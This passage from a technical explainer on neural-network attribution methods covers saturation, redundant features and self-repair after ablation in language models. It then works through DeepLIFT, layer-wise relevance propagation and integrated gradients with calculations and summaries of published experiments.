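Yavuz's later experiments come close. They used two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is Scar. Yavuz selected 12 neurons and copied in the values they took on a simpler question with the answer Simba, which usually made the model prefer Simba to Scar. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where the full set changed the model's preference, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone in 3 of 10 cases for one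 model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. If both subsets hold the copied values, returning either one to its original values leaves the new preference in place.

But the neurons' effects were mostly additive. Such alternatives were also much more common when the model started with only a small preference for the correct answer (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13). Much of this redundancy therefore probably comes from asking only whether the preference switched. Each neuron can still change the size of the preference, in which case the gradients need not be zero.

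### Blacking out the pixels with large gradients

Saturation can also make unimportant features look important. When the gradients of the important pixels are tiny, rescaling the gradient map for display makes the other gradients stand out. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues examined a photograph that an image classifier labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it.

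Sundararajan and colleagues considered whether the network used those areas in a way people would not expect or the gradients were a poor measure of importance. To find out, they blacked out parts of the image to the left of the camera and above it, and ran the classifier again. The label stayed the same and its probability rose to 0.9966. In the altered image, most of the large gradients still fell outside the camera. The researchers concluded that the blacked-out areas were irrelevant and the gradients misleading, and they report that gradients often missed the relevant pixels in other images too.

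The result is good evidence that the classifier didn't need the blacked-out areas, but "irrelevant" may be too strong. Near 1, a small rise in probability can correspond to a larger change in the logits. The logit margin rose from about 5.07 to 5.67, so those areas had been counting slightly against the label. The map used the absolute size of each gradient, so it did not separate evidence for the camera from evidence against it. The test is also a form of occlusion, so the label would have stayed the same if the background and the camera had each been enough to produce it. That seems unlikely for this photograph, but the test cannot rule it out.

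### An image with two sufficient patches

Nobody knows for certain which pixels in a photograph a network relied on. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by using the network itself to generate images. They started from random noise and kept the weights of a trained image classifier fixed. They then adjusted the pixels in two patches until, as in the two-feature network, each patch alone produced a chosen output for a class and both together produced that same output.

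Khakzar and colleagues hold that an attribution method should credit both patches equally. They added up the credit each method gave to each patch and measured how strongly the two totals correlated across images. A method that credits only one patch gets a low score.

They also built images in which one patch determined the output and the other had no effect, whether or not the first was present. For these images, they compared the credit on the irrelevant patch with the total credit, so a lower score is better. Here are the results for six of the nine methods.

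| Method | How it works | Two sufficient patches (higher is better) | Irrelevant patch (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient that drops negative values at each ReLU | 0.703 | 0.704 |
| Gradient | Plain input gradient | 0.310 | 0.835 |
| Grad-CAM | Coarse heatmap from a late layer | 0.243 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients on a path from the baseline | 0.212 | 0.534 |
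| IBA | Adds noise to hidden features and keeps those that are needed | −0.223 | 0.211 |
| Extremal Perturbation | Finds the smallest region that preserves the prediction | −0.680 | 0.047 |

Extremal Perturbation usually credited only one patch, which follows from its design, since one patch is enough to preserve the prediction and is smaller than two. IBA also tended to favour one patch. Most of the other methods credited both, but Khakzar and colleagues warn that some may do so only because they credit everything. The clearest case is guided backpropagation, which has the best score for the two sufficient patches but also gives a lot of credit to a patch that does nothing. Of the six methods, only Grad-CAM has both a positive score for the sufficient patches and a low score for the patch that does nothing.

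The plain gradient surprisingly beats integrated gradients on the first test, even though the images were designed to saturate the output. The scoring probably explains part of this, because a correlation ignores size. Gradients that are a thousand times too small on both patches score as well as gradients of the right size. The scoring may also penalise methods that satisfy completeness. The images were built to reach a fixed output, so the total credit hardly varies, and any credit one patch gains must come from the other patch or the background. The experiment therefore shows which methods give too little credit to one of two redundant features, but it does not show that the plain gradient works well under saturation.

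### When a language model compensates for a missing part

Removing a component of a language model can also have less effect than its role suggests, because other components respond to the removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a 7-billion-parameter model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with the output it gave on other prompts. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the logit of the model's top choice, and some late layers that normally lower that logit lowered it less. When the layer with the replaced output was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

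Earlier researchers suggested that such backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off units, but this model was trained without it. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the layer that acts in the intact model is responsible, or the layers that take over when it is removed. Mueller classifies this as preemption, which suggests crediting the layer that acted.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same effect on ordinary text after removing single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. The paper compares how much a head adds directly to the correct word's logit with how much the logit falls when the head is removed. If a head adds 0.5 and the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up 0.3. This compensation varied widely from word to word, and sometimes removing a head raised the logit.

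Possibly 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales the model's internal state to a standard size just before the output. Removing a head usually shrinks that state, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. This part of the repair happens without any other component doing what the removed head did.

Freezing the components that respond to an ablation shows how much their compensation hides. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) removed heads that help a model pick the right name to complete a sentence, and measured the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. In a 410-million-parameter model, the heads had contributed about 0.80 to this gap, yet removing them widened it by 0.07. Removing them while holding the main responding heads at their normal values shrank the gap by 0.73. In a 12-billion-parameter model, the heads had contributed 0.85,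 and removing them shrank the gap by 0.58 without freezing and 1.02 with it. Ablation without freezing therefore hid the heads' whole contribution in the small model and about a third of it in the large one, though the experiment used only one kind of templated sentence.

An ablation's small effect may or may not be misleading, depending on why it is small. Rushing and Nanda give an example in which one component adds x to a logit and a later component subtracts 0.7x in response. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. This is a fair measure of the first component's overall effect, since no backup component has compensated for its removal.

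Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most apparent self-repair works this way. In four models that were judging statements true or false, they weakened, in steps, the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict and measured how later units responded. Of the 81 units they tested, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change, whereas a dormant backup should do nothing until the signal falls past some level. Fifty-two of the 68 had been counteracting the signal all along. The tested units all visibly promote or suppress words for true and false, so the proportions may not hold for other units.

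Gupta and colleagues' results suggest that counteracting units may not explain all of the repair. When they removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, an older language model, the rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost gap. Heads known to suppress the predicted name accounted for only 0.32 of that, while changes in all the other heads and layers accounted for 0.51. Some of that 0.51 may come from counteracting units they hadn't identified, so the figures don't show how much of the repair came from true backups.

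## How do reference-based methods pass credit through a flat unit?

Reference-based methods replace a unit's slope at the input with its average slope between the baseline and the input. A ReLU that is off at the input has a slope of zero there, but if it was on at the baseline, its output differs between the two, so its average slope is not zero and credit can pass through. The best-known reference-based method is DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in 2016 and revised in 2017. Like a gradient, it requires only one backward pass. But its simplest form can give no credit to a feature that the output depends on, and it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

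### The rules of DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT first runs the network twice, once on the baseline and once on the actual input. For every unit t, it records the value t⁰ at the baseline and the value t at the input, and takes the difference Δt = t − t⁰. Shrikumar and colleagues write C(x, t) for x's contribution to Δt and require the contributions to add up to Δt, a property they call summation-to-delta. This is the same requirement as completeness, but it applies to the units inside the network as well as to the output.

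The multiplier of x for t is the contribution divided by the difference:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

It does the job of a partial derivative, but over a finite step. Multipliers also combine like derivatives. If x reaches z through the hidden units y₁, y₂ and so on, then

m(x, z) = m(x, y₁) · m(y₁, z) + m(x, y₂) · m(y₂, z) + …

One pass from the output back to the input therefore gives a multiplier for every feature. Each feature's attribution is its multiplier times the difference between its value and its baseline value.

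Two rules give the multipliers for most single operations. The Linear rule applies to weighted sums and uses the weight as the multiplier, which is also the derivative. A bias, the constant in a weighted sum, is the same in both runs, so it drops out of the difference and gets no credit. The Rescale rule applies to activation functions. An activation function has only one input, so that input gets credit for all of the change in the output, and the multiplier is Δy/Δx. When Δx is close to zero, this ratio is numerically unstable, so the program uses the derivative instead.

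Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues proved in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) that DeepLIFT with these two rules is backpropagation with one substitution. Wherever backpropagation uses an activation function's slope f′(z), DeepLIFT uses (f(z) − f(z⁰))/(z − z⁰), the average slope between the two runs.

### The two-feature network by hand

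In the network with two redundant features, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), let u be the ReLU's input and h its output.

| Quantity | At the baseline (0, 0) | At the input (1, 1) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = 1 − i₁ − i₂ | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| h = ReLU(u) | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| y = 1 − h | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ReLU's multiplier is −1 divided by −2, or 0.5, although its derivative at u = −1 is 0. The weight from each feature to u is −1, and so is the weight from h to y. Each feature's multiplier for y is therefore (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Each feature has moved by 1, so each gets 0.5, and together they account for the whole rise. (The text of the 2017 paper says that dy/dh is zero here, but dy/dh is −1 everywhere. The derivative that is zero is that of h with respect to u.)

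Moving further into the flat region doesn't change the credit. At (2, 2), u is −3 and the ReLU's multiplier falls to 0.25, but each feature has moved by 2, so each still gets 0.5.

Smooth units work the same way. In the earlier example with three features, the sigmoid was almost flat at the input, but it rises by 0.5 from the baseline while its input rises by 10, so its average slope is about 0.05. The three features then get credit of about 1, 2 and 2, which add up to the output's rise of 5.

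Average slopes also prevent a feature's score from jumping when a unit switches on. Shrikumar and colleagues consider ReLU(x − 10) with a baseline of 0. Just above x = 10, the output is barely more than zero, but the slope has jumped from 0 to 1, so gradient × input gives x a score of just over 10. (If the bias also gets a score, it is −10.) DeepLIFT gives x a score equal to the tiny rise in output.

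Max-pooling is still difficult to handle. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT gave all the credit for a change in the pooled value to the largest unit in the block, so a unit with a nearly equal value still got no credit. In 2017 Shrikumar and colleagues listed how to treat maxima as an open question.

### When the output needs both inputs

The network for a minimum described earlier, min(i₁, i₂) = i₁ − ReLU(i₁ − i₂), shows the limits of the Rescale rule, which gives credit only to the smaller input. With a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (5, 3), the output rises from 0 to 3. The ReLU's input and output both rise from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 1. The first feature contributes 5 through the direct connection and −5 through the ReLU, for a total of 0. The second contributes 3 through the ReLU, so it gets all the credit. If we swap the values, the ReLU's output stays at 0 and the first feature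 gets all the credit.

Gradient × input gives the same answer. Integrated gradients does too, because the second feature is smaller than the first at every point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (5, 3).

Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading, since a minimum depends on both inputs, so they introduced a third rule, RevealCancel. The rule separates the positive and negative changes that reach an activation function. It measures each group's effect twice, once alone and once with the other group already present, and averages the results.

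In this example the positive change is 5, from i₁, and the negative change is −3, from i₂. On its own, the positive change raises the ReLU's output from 0 to 5. When the negative change is already present, it raises the ReLU's input from −3 to 2 and the output from 0 to 2, so its average effect is 3.5. The negative change has no effect on its own and lowers the output from 5 to 2 when the positive change is present, so its average effect is −1.5. The final output is i₁ minus the ReLU's output, so i₁ gets 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and i₂ gets −(−1.5) = 1.5.

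RevealCancel takes its averaging from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff. To compute it, an analyst switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, notes how much each switch changes the output, and averages each feature's change over all orders. Here, whichever feature is switched second raises the output by 3, so each feature's average is 1.5.

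| Method | Credit to i₁ = 5 | Credit to i₂ = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Shapley value | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Occlusion, one feature at a time | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function at the input (1, 3). Their method, integrated gradients, assigns all the credit to the smaller input, which they call the critical variable, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally. They say it "seems somewhat subjective" to prefer either result.

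Both answers make sense. Suppose a bank lends the smaller of two limits, $50,000 based on income and $30,000 based on collateral. The collateral determines the size of the loan, but the customer would get nothing without an income.

One argument for splitting the credit is that giving it all to one input is unstable. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to i₂ at (3.01, 3) and all of it to i₁ at (2.99, 3), though the two points are almost identical. If the values are equal, the whole straight path runs along the line i₁ = i₂, where the slopes are undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that integrated gradients is undefined in the same case for a maximum. RevealCancel gives each input half of the minimum, which changes without jumps.

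Sundararajan and colleagues note two problems with exact Shapley values. The number of orders becomes gigantic for an image with thousands of pixels, and the partly switched inputs may be unlike anything in the network's training data. RevealCancel avoids both problems because it splits credit between only two groups at each unit, but its scores for a deep network only approximate the Shapley values.

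RevealCancel can also amplify noise. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(z − 4), and changes of 5 and −3 move z from 0 to 2. The unit is off at both values of z, so Rescale gives neither change any credit. RevealCancel gives them 0.5 and −0.5, because the positive change would have switched the unit on by itself. If the unit detects a pattern that isn't in the input, those scores are spurious.

### Finding two motifs in simulated DNA

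Shrikumar and colleagues tested the rules on artificial DNA, where they knew which letters mattered. They generated random sequences of 200 letters and inserted up to three copies each of two motifs, the short patterns that the regulatory proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind to. A quarter of the sequences contained both motifs, a quarter only GATA1's, a quarter only TAL1's and a quarter neither. They trained one network to predict whether each sequence contained GATA1's motif, whether it contained TAL1's, and whether it contained both.

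For each test sequence, they found the five places that best matched each motif and added up the importance each method gave them. A good method should give TAL1's motif a high score for the TAL1 question, a low score for the GATA1 question and, when both motifs are present, a high score for the question about both.

On the question about both motifs, gradient × input sometimes gave strong TAL1 matches a score of zero or less, even though the sequence contained both motifs. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with Rescale sometimes made the same error. DeepLIFT with RevealCancel and guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients, never did. But guided backpropagation also credited TAL1's motif on the GATA1 question, where that motif was irrelevant.

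Rescale and integrated gradients both pass credit through flat units, so ordinary saturation is unlikely to be the main reason they missed TAL1. Checking whether both motifs are present resembles taking a minimum, and these two methods credit only one input of a minimum. The experiment is therefore better evidence for RevealCancel than for using a baseline.

With gradient × input, importance also jumped when a match became strong enough to switch a unit on, then hardly increased as the match got stronger. Some weak, accidental matches therefore scored far too high. With the methods that use a baseline, importance rose more gradually.

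The best combination for these sequences used RevealCancel only in the final, fully connected layer and Rescale in the earlier convolutional layers, which detect local patterns. Using RevealCancel in every layer added noise, probably for the reason given above, although it worked best on handwritten digits. The designers of DeepLIFT chose both the simulation and the criteria, and could pick the combination of rules after seeing the results, so this test doesn't show how well the combination would work on real DNA.

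### Why layer-wise relevance propagation does not help with ReLUs

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, also sends scores backward without explicitly using gradients. It starts by setting the output's relevance equal to its value. Each unit then divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each one added to its input.

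In 2016 Shrikumar and colleagues showed that the original rule reduces to gradient × input when the activation functions are ReLUs. Suppose unit i feeds unit j, which feeds the output k, and write a for a unit's value and w for a weight. If the biases also get their share, k passes the fraction aⱼwⱼₖ/aₖ of its relevance to j, and j passes the fraction aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ of that to i. The output starts with relevance aₖ, so i receives aₖ × (aⱼwⱼₖ/aₖ) × (aᵢwᵢⱼ/aⱼ) = aᵢwᵢⱼwⱼₖ, which is its value times the gradient along that route. A ReLU that is off has the value zero, so it gets no relevance and passes none on.

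For example, in the two-feature network at (1, 1), the output is 1 − h with h = 0, so all the relevance goes to the constant 1 and both features get zero. Starting from a value other than the output's own only multiplies the scores by a common factor, so both features still get zero.

The equivalence does not hold for other activation functions. Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP replaces the slope f′(z) with f(z)/z. These are the same for a ReLU, but for tanh, f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. At z = 5 it is 0.2, while the derivative is 0.00018, so LRP passes credit through a saturated tanh. For a sigmoid, the ratio is unusable near z = 0, because σ(0) is 0.5 and dividing by a tiny z gives an enormous number. In their tests on sigmoid networks, LRP assigned its credit to just a few features.

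Ancona and colleagues also found that DeepLIFT with Rescale, LRP and gradient × input give identical scores when a ReLU network has no biases and the baseline is all zeros. Doubling the input of such a network doubles its output, so the output cannot level off along the line from the baseline. The network for the minimum has no biases, which is why Rescale and gradient × input agreed on it.

Later versions of LRP often pass relevance only to units with a positive contribution. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested such rules by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, starting from the last layer, and checking whether the maps changed. Of the modified backpropagation methods they tested, only DeepLIFT produced maps that depended properly on the later layers. Multiplying many layers of purely positive shares eventually gives nearly the same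 pattern whatever the starting point, so the maps for a cat and a dog in one photograph can be almost identical. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions mix at each layer, and it also failed when Sixt and colleagues removed that mixing.

### Different scores for the same function

The main theoretical objection to DeepLIFT concerns implementation invariance, the requirement that an attribution method give identical scores for two networks whose outputs agree on every input. Gradients meet it because they depend only on the function. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that DeepLIFT does not, using these two networks:

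f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner parts differ only when x₁ is below 1, where both outputs are zero, so f and g are the same function. Both outputs rise from 0 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1 at the input (3, 1).

In f, the outer ReLU's input goes from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1. Its multiplier is 0.5, which halves the contributions of both features, so x₁ gets 1.5 and x₂ gets −0.5. In g, the threshold of 1 is inside an inner ReLU that takes only x₁. Its input goes from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so its multiplier is 2/3. The outer ReLU's multiplier is 1, so x₁ gets 2 and x₂ gets −1.

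| Method | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in f | Scores of x₁ and x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 and −1 | 3 and −1 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale | 1.5 and −0.5 | 2 and −1 |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | 1.5 and −0.5 | 1.5 and −0.5 |

Sundararajan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to a failure of the chain rule for finite differences. The rule fails when a unit combines several inputs, because one average slope is then applied to all of them, and that slope depends on where the network's thresholds are. It holds along a single chain of units, because the intermediate differences cancel. RevealCancel's results agree for these two networks, but the method doesn't guarantee agreement in general.

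The objection matters in practice because training can reach different weights that compute the same function. Two such models would then get different explanations even though they behave identically. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) gives an extreme case. It adds a layer to an image classifier without changing the classifier's output, and one of the positive-only LRP rules then moves nearly all its credit to parts of the image that have no connection to the output. This demonstration doesn't apply to DeepLIFT, which keeps negative contributions.

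*Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (2018) accepts that DeepLIFT lacks invariance but defends this as a trade-off for speed, since DeepLIFT doesn't have to compute gradients at many points. Equivalent networks should get only slightly different scores, according to the paper. Its own comparison favoured DeepLIFT's default rules over a version of integrated gradients, but it notes that DeepLIFT may not always be the better choice. In *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, Pahde (2023) responds to the same criticism by rewriting networks into a standard form before applying the rules.

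Some evidence also suggests that Rescale and integrated gradients can differ little in practice. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves that Rescale amounts to applying integrated gradients one layer at a time. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' scores were very highly correlated on several image classifiers and a simple text classifier.

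The agreement did not hold for an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates multiply one activation by another. The Linear and Rescale rules don't cover products, and using a product's ordinary derivative breaks completeness. For example, ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂) rises by 2 between a baseline of zeros and the input (3, 1), but using the ordinary derivative for the product gives each feature 2, for a total of 4. The 2016 version of DeepLIFT included a rule for products that would give each feature 1. Transformers also multiply activations and need their own modified backward passes.

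### How much depends on the reference

DeepLIFT recovers credit only if the baseline is outside the flat region. With a baseline of (1, 0) for the two-feature network at (1, 1), the ReLU outputs 0 for both the baseline and the input, so its multiplier is 0 and each feature gets 0 instead of 0.5.

Shrikumar and colleagues call the choice of baseline critical and recommend relying on knowledge of the subject or using several baselines. According to the DeepLIFT code page, finding the best baselines is an open problem. A defender of reference-based methods can reply that gradient × input also has a baseline, usually an unstated zero, and that choosing one openly is better.

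In genomics, researchers have settled on using shuffled copies of the input sequence as references. The shuffling keeps the frequency of each pair of neighbouring letters but breaks up the motifs, and they average the scores over many copies. tangermeme's *Tutorial A3 Deep LIFT SHAP*, part of a software toolkit for genomics, calls the choice of reference critical but says that good ones are fairly easy to generate for DNA. Photographs have no equally obvious equivalent of a shuffled sequence. The tutorial calls averaging over references DeepLIFT/SHAP, a name that also refers to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which connected DeepLIFT to Shapley values.

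### Use and standing in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still regularly use DeepLIFT on models that take DNA sequences as input. *ChromBPNet*, a 2025 model that predicts which stretches of DNA are accessible to proteins, averages DeepLIFT scores over 20 shuffled sequences. *Multiscale footprints reveal the organization of cis-regulatory elements*, also from 2025, does the same with a different model. In 2026, *Distinctive DNA sequence features define epigenetic longevity of inflammatory memory* used DeepLIFT to search for the motifs behind changes in DNA accessibility during inflammation.

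It is less established in medical imaging. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) reports that researchers have applied it to small patches of colon cancer slides, but it is not yet standard in clinical work. The review advises users to try several baselines, compare the results with integrated gradients or occlusion, and report whether the contributions add up to the change in the output.

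People often use the simpler Rescale rule. Captum, a widely used PyTorch library, supports only this rule, according to its *deep lift* page. The page recommends DeepLIFT over integrated gradients for large datasets because it is much faster and gives results of comparable quality. Captum's code therefore passes credit through flat units but lacks RevealCancel's treatment of inputs that are needed together.

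*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) argues that DeepLIFT's scores are stable under small changes to the input or the weights, as long as no unit switches on or off. It also argues that the method fails a symmetry requirement because its multipliers depend on each feature's particular routes through the network. The stability proof assumes that multipliers stay constant until a unit switches, but a flat unit's multiplier changes, though smoothly. In the example above, it fell from 0.5 to 0.25 between (1, 1) and (2, 2).

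The least favourable recent evidence comes from Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*. They compared DeepLIFT, integrated gradients and three other methods on three large DNA models that predict where five proteins bind. No two methods had an average rank correlation above 0.4. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed best on the 20 most important positions, sharing about 13 of them (an overlap score of 0.494). Ancona and colleagues found much stronger agreement on simpler networks. The models' multiplications may explain part of the difference, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test this.

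Zhou and colleagues also masked positions in order of importance and measured how fast the prediction fell. For CTCF, a protein with a long and distinctive motif, masking by DeepLIFT's ranking lowered one model's prediction more slowly than masking by the rankings of integrated gradients, LIME or single-letter mutation. In the same model, all five methods usually located CTCF's motif reasonably well, but their typical overlap with GATA1's real binding sites was 0.2 to 0.4, and for two other proteins it was close to zero. The near-zero results may not mean the methods failed, since a model can predict binding from the overall mix of letters in the sequence without using the motif. Masking avoids that ambiguity because it tests the scores against the model's output.

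## How does integrating gradients along a path recover the missing credit?

Integrated gradients (IG) averages a feature's gradient over many points between the baseline and the input. A feature whose gradient is zero at the input still gets credit for the part of the path where the output was changing. Sundararajan and colleagues developed the method in 2016 and 2017. It uses only ordinary gradients, so unlike DeepLIFT it gives the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. But it takes many backward passes instead of one, its scores depend on the baseline, and they can poorly predict the effect of a small change to the input.

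### From an average gradient to complete credit

Let x′ be the baseline and x the input. As α rises from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from one to the other. The score of feature i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The integral is the average of the feature's partial derivative along the line. IG is therefore gradient × input, with this average in place of the gradient at the input.

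Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output at each point on the line. By the chain rule,

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)).

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the IG scores, so the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′).

IG also satisfies Sensitivity(a). The factor (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) gives every unchanged feature a score of zero, so by completeness the one feature that differs receives the whole change in the output. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that completeness alone would not be enough to guarantee Sensitivity(a).

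In the one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), x goes from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the average slope is 0.5 and the feature's credit is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full increase in the output. An input of 10 would give the same credit, because the slope would be 1 for only a tenth of the path, making the average slope 0.1 and the credit 10 × 0.1 = 1.

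In the network with two redundant features, y = 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) passes through the points (α, α). The ReLU's input there is 1 − 2α, so the gradient for each feature is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 afterwards. Each feature changes by 1 and its gradient averages 0.5 along the path, so its credit is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

### How many steps the integral needs

A program approximates the integral by computing the gradients at m evenly spaced points and averaging them. Sundararajan and colleagues use the points α = 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, which is the input itself. Here are the results for the one-ReLU example and the smooth function used earlier.

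| Steps | 1 − ReLU(1 − x), from 0 to 2 | 1 − e^(−5x), from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.034 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.578 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.944 |
| Exact integral | 1 | 0.993 |

With one step, the only point is the input, so the method falls back to gradient × input and fails in the same way. Five steps put two points, 0.4 and 0.8, on the sloping part of the ReLU example. (With 50 steps, one point lands exactly on the corner at x = 1, where standard software sets the slope to 0.)

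The placement of the points matters too. If each point is in the middle of its step instead of at the end, five steps give 0.953 for the smooth function, which is more accurate than the table's result for 50 steps.

Completeness provides an error check. Running the model on the baseline and the input gives f(x) − f(x′), and if the scores don't add up to that difference, the approximation should use more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system because it was highly nonlinear. The check can miss errors that cancel, such as one feature's score being too high by 0.1 and another's too low by 0.1.

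### Why a straight line?

Many other paths lead from the baseline to the input. A path method integrates each partial derivative along its chosen path, and the same argument shows that the scores still add up to f(x) − f(x′). But the path affects how much of that total each feature gets. Take f = x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). If x₁ changes first, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. In the opposite order, x₁ gets it all. The straight line gives each 0.5. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show this geometrically, with x₁ getting the area under the path and x₂ the area above it.

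Sundararajan and colleagues defended the straight-line path in two steps. They first cited a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing a project's cost among the people whose demands caused it. They took the theorem to show that only path methods satisfy completeness, implementation invariance, Sensitivity(b) and linearity. (Linearity requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs.) They then argued that only the straight line preserves symmetry, which means that interchangeable features get equal scores whenever their values are equal at the baseline and equal at the input.

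Researchers later found mistakes in both steps. Lundstrom and colleagues noted that Friedman's theorem covers only costs that never fall as demand rises, and only shares that are never negative. A network's output can fall as a feature increases, so its attributions must sometimes be negative. Without Friedman's restrictions, the four axioms also allow paths that his theorem excludes, on which a feature moves back and forth.

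Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the result by adding an axiom that no feature may get a negative score if moving features from their baseline values towards their input values never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy all the axioms are then exactly those that average the scores from paths on which no feature moves back towards its baseline value. These methods include the Shapley value, because each order of switching the features one at a time is such a path.

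Lerma and Lucas found the gap in the symmetry argument. Symmetry only restricts the path when two features start equal and end equal, so the path may curve in all other cases. They constructed such a curved path but called it artificial, and saw no reason to stop using the straight line.

The path can also depend on the model. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) uses the model's gradients to choose the path, and proves that the result preserves symmetry. The proof seems right under the original definition, because interchangeable features that start with equal values have equal gradients and so move together along the path, though Sarpong and Commey write that the method loses this property. The straight line is special in this respect only if one path has to work for every function, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also notes.

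Lundstrom and Razaviyayn restored IG's uniqueness by requiring that the scores stay the same when units change, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius. If a method uses a single path along which no feature's value reverses direction, this requirement and symmetry together force that path to be the straight line.

The original proof of completeness also needed correcting, because it assumed only that f is continuous and has a derivative almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas point to Cantor's staircase, a function that meets both conditions and climbs from 0 to 1 even though its slope is zero almost everywhere. IG would give its only feature no credit. Common networks can't behave like this because their steepness is limited, and for them completeness holds if f has a derivative at almost every point of the path.

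These repairs strengthen the case for IG, but the axioms do not show that it is the right method. For f = x₁²x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), IG gives x₁ two-thirds of the credit because x₁ appears twice in the product. The Shapley value gives each feature half because both are needed for a nonzero output. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best method.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They prove that any method with completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) gives gradient × input plus a remainder, and that for suitably stable methods the remainder is small when the function has little curvature. They worry that such methods may therefore share the known faults of gradient × input. But a function that saturates must curve, so the remainder can be large.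 In the smooth example, gradient × input is 0.034 and the remainder is 0.96, so the remainder contains almost all the recovered credit.

### Conductance, the same idea for hidden units

Dhamdhere and colleagues extended IG to units inside the network. By the chain rule, ∂f/∂xᵢ is a sum over the units of a layer, in which each unit y contributes ∂f/∂y · ∂y/∂xᵢ. Conductance takes one unit's term, integrates it along the straight line and adds up the results over all features:

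Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

The conductances of all the units in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′). In the paper's earlier example, y = 2x and the output f is y capped at 1. At x = 1, the gradient of f with respect to y, multiplied by y's value, is zero. Between x = 0 and x = 1, ∂f/∂y is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, while ∂y/∂x is always 2. The product of the two derivatives averages 1 over the path, so y gets the full credit of 1.

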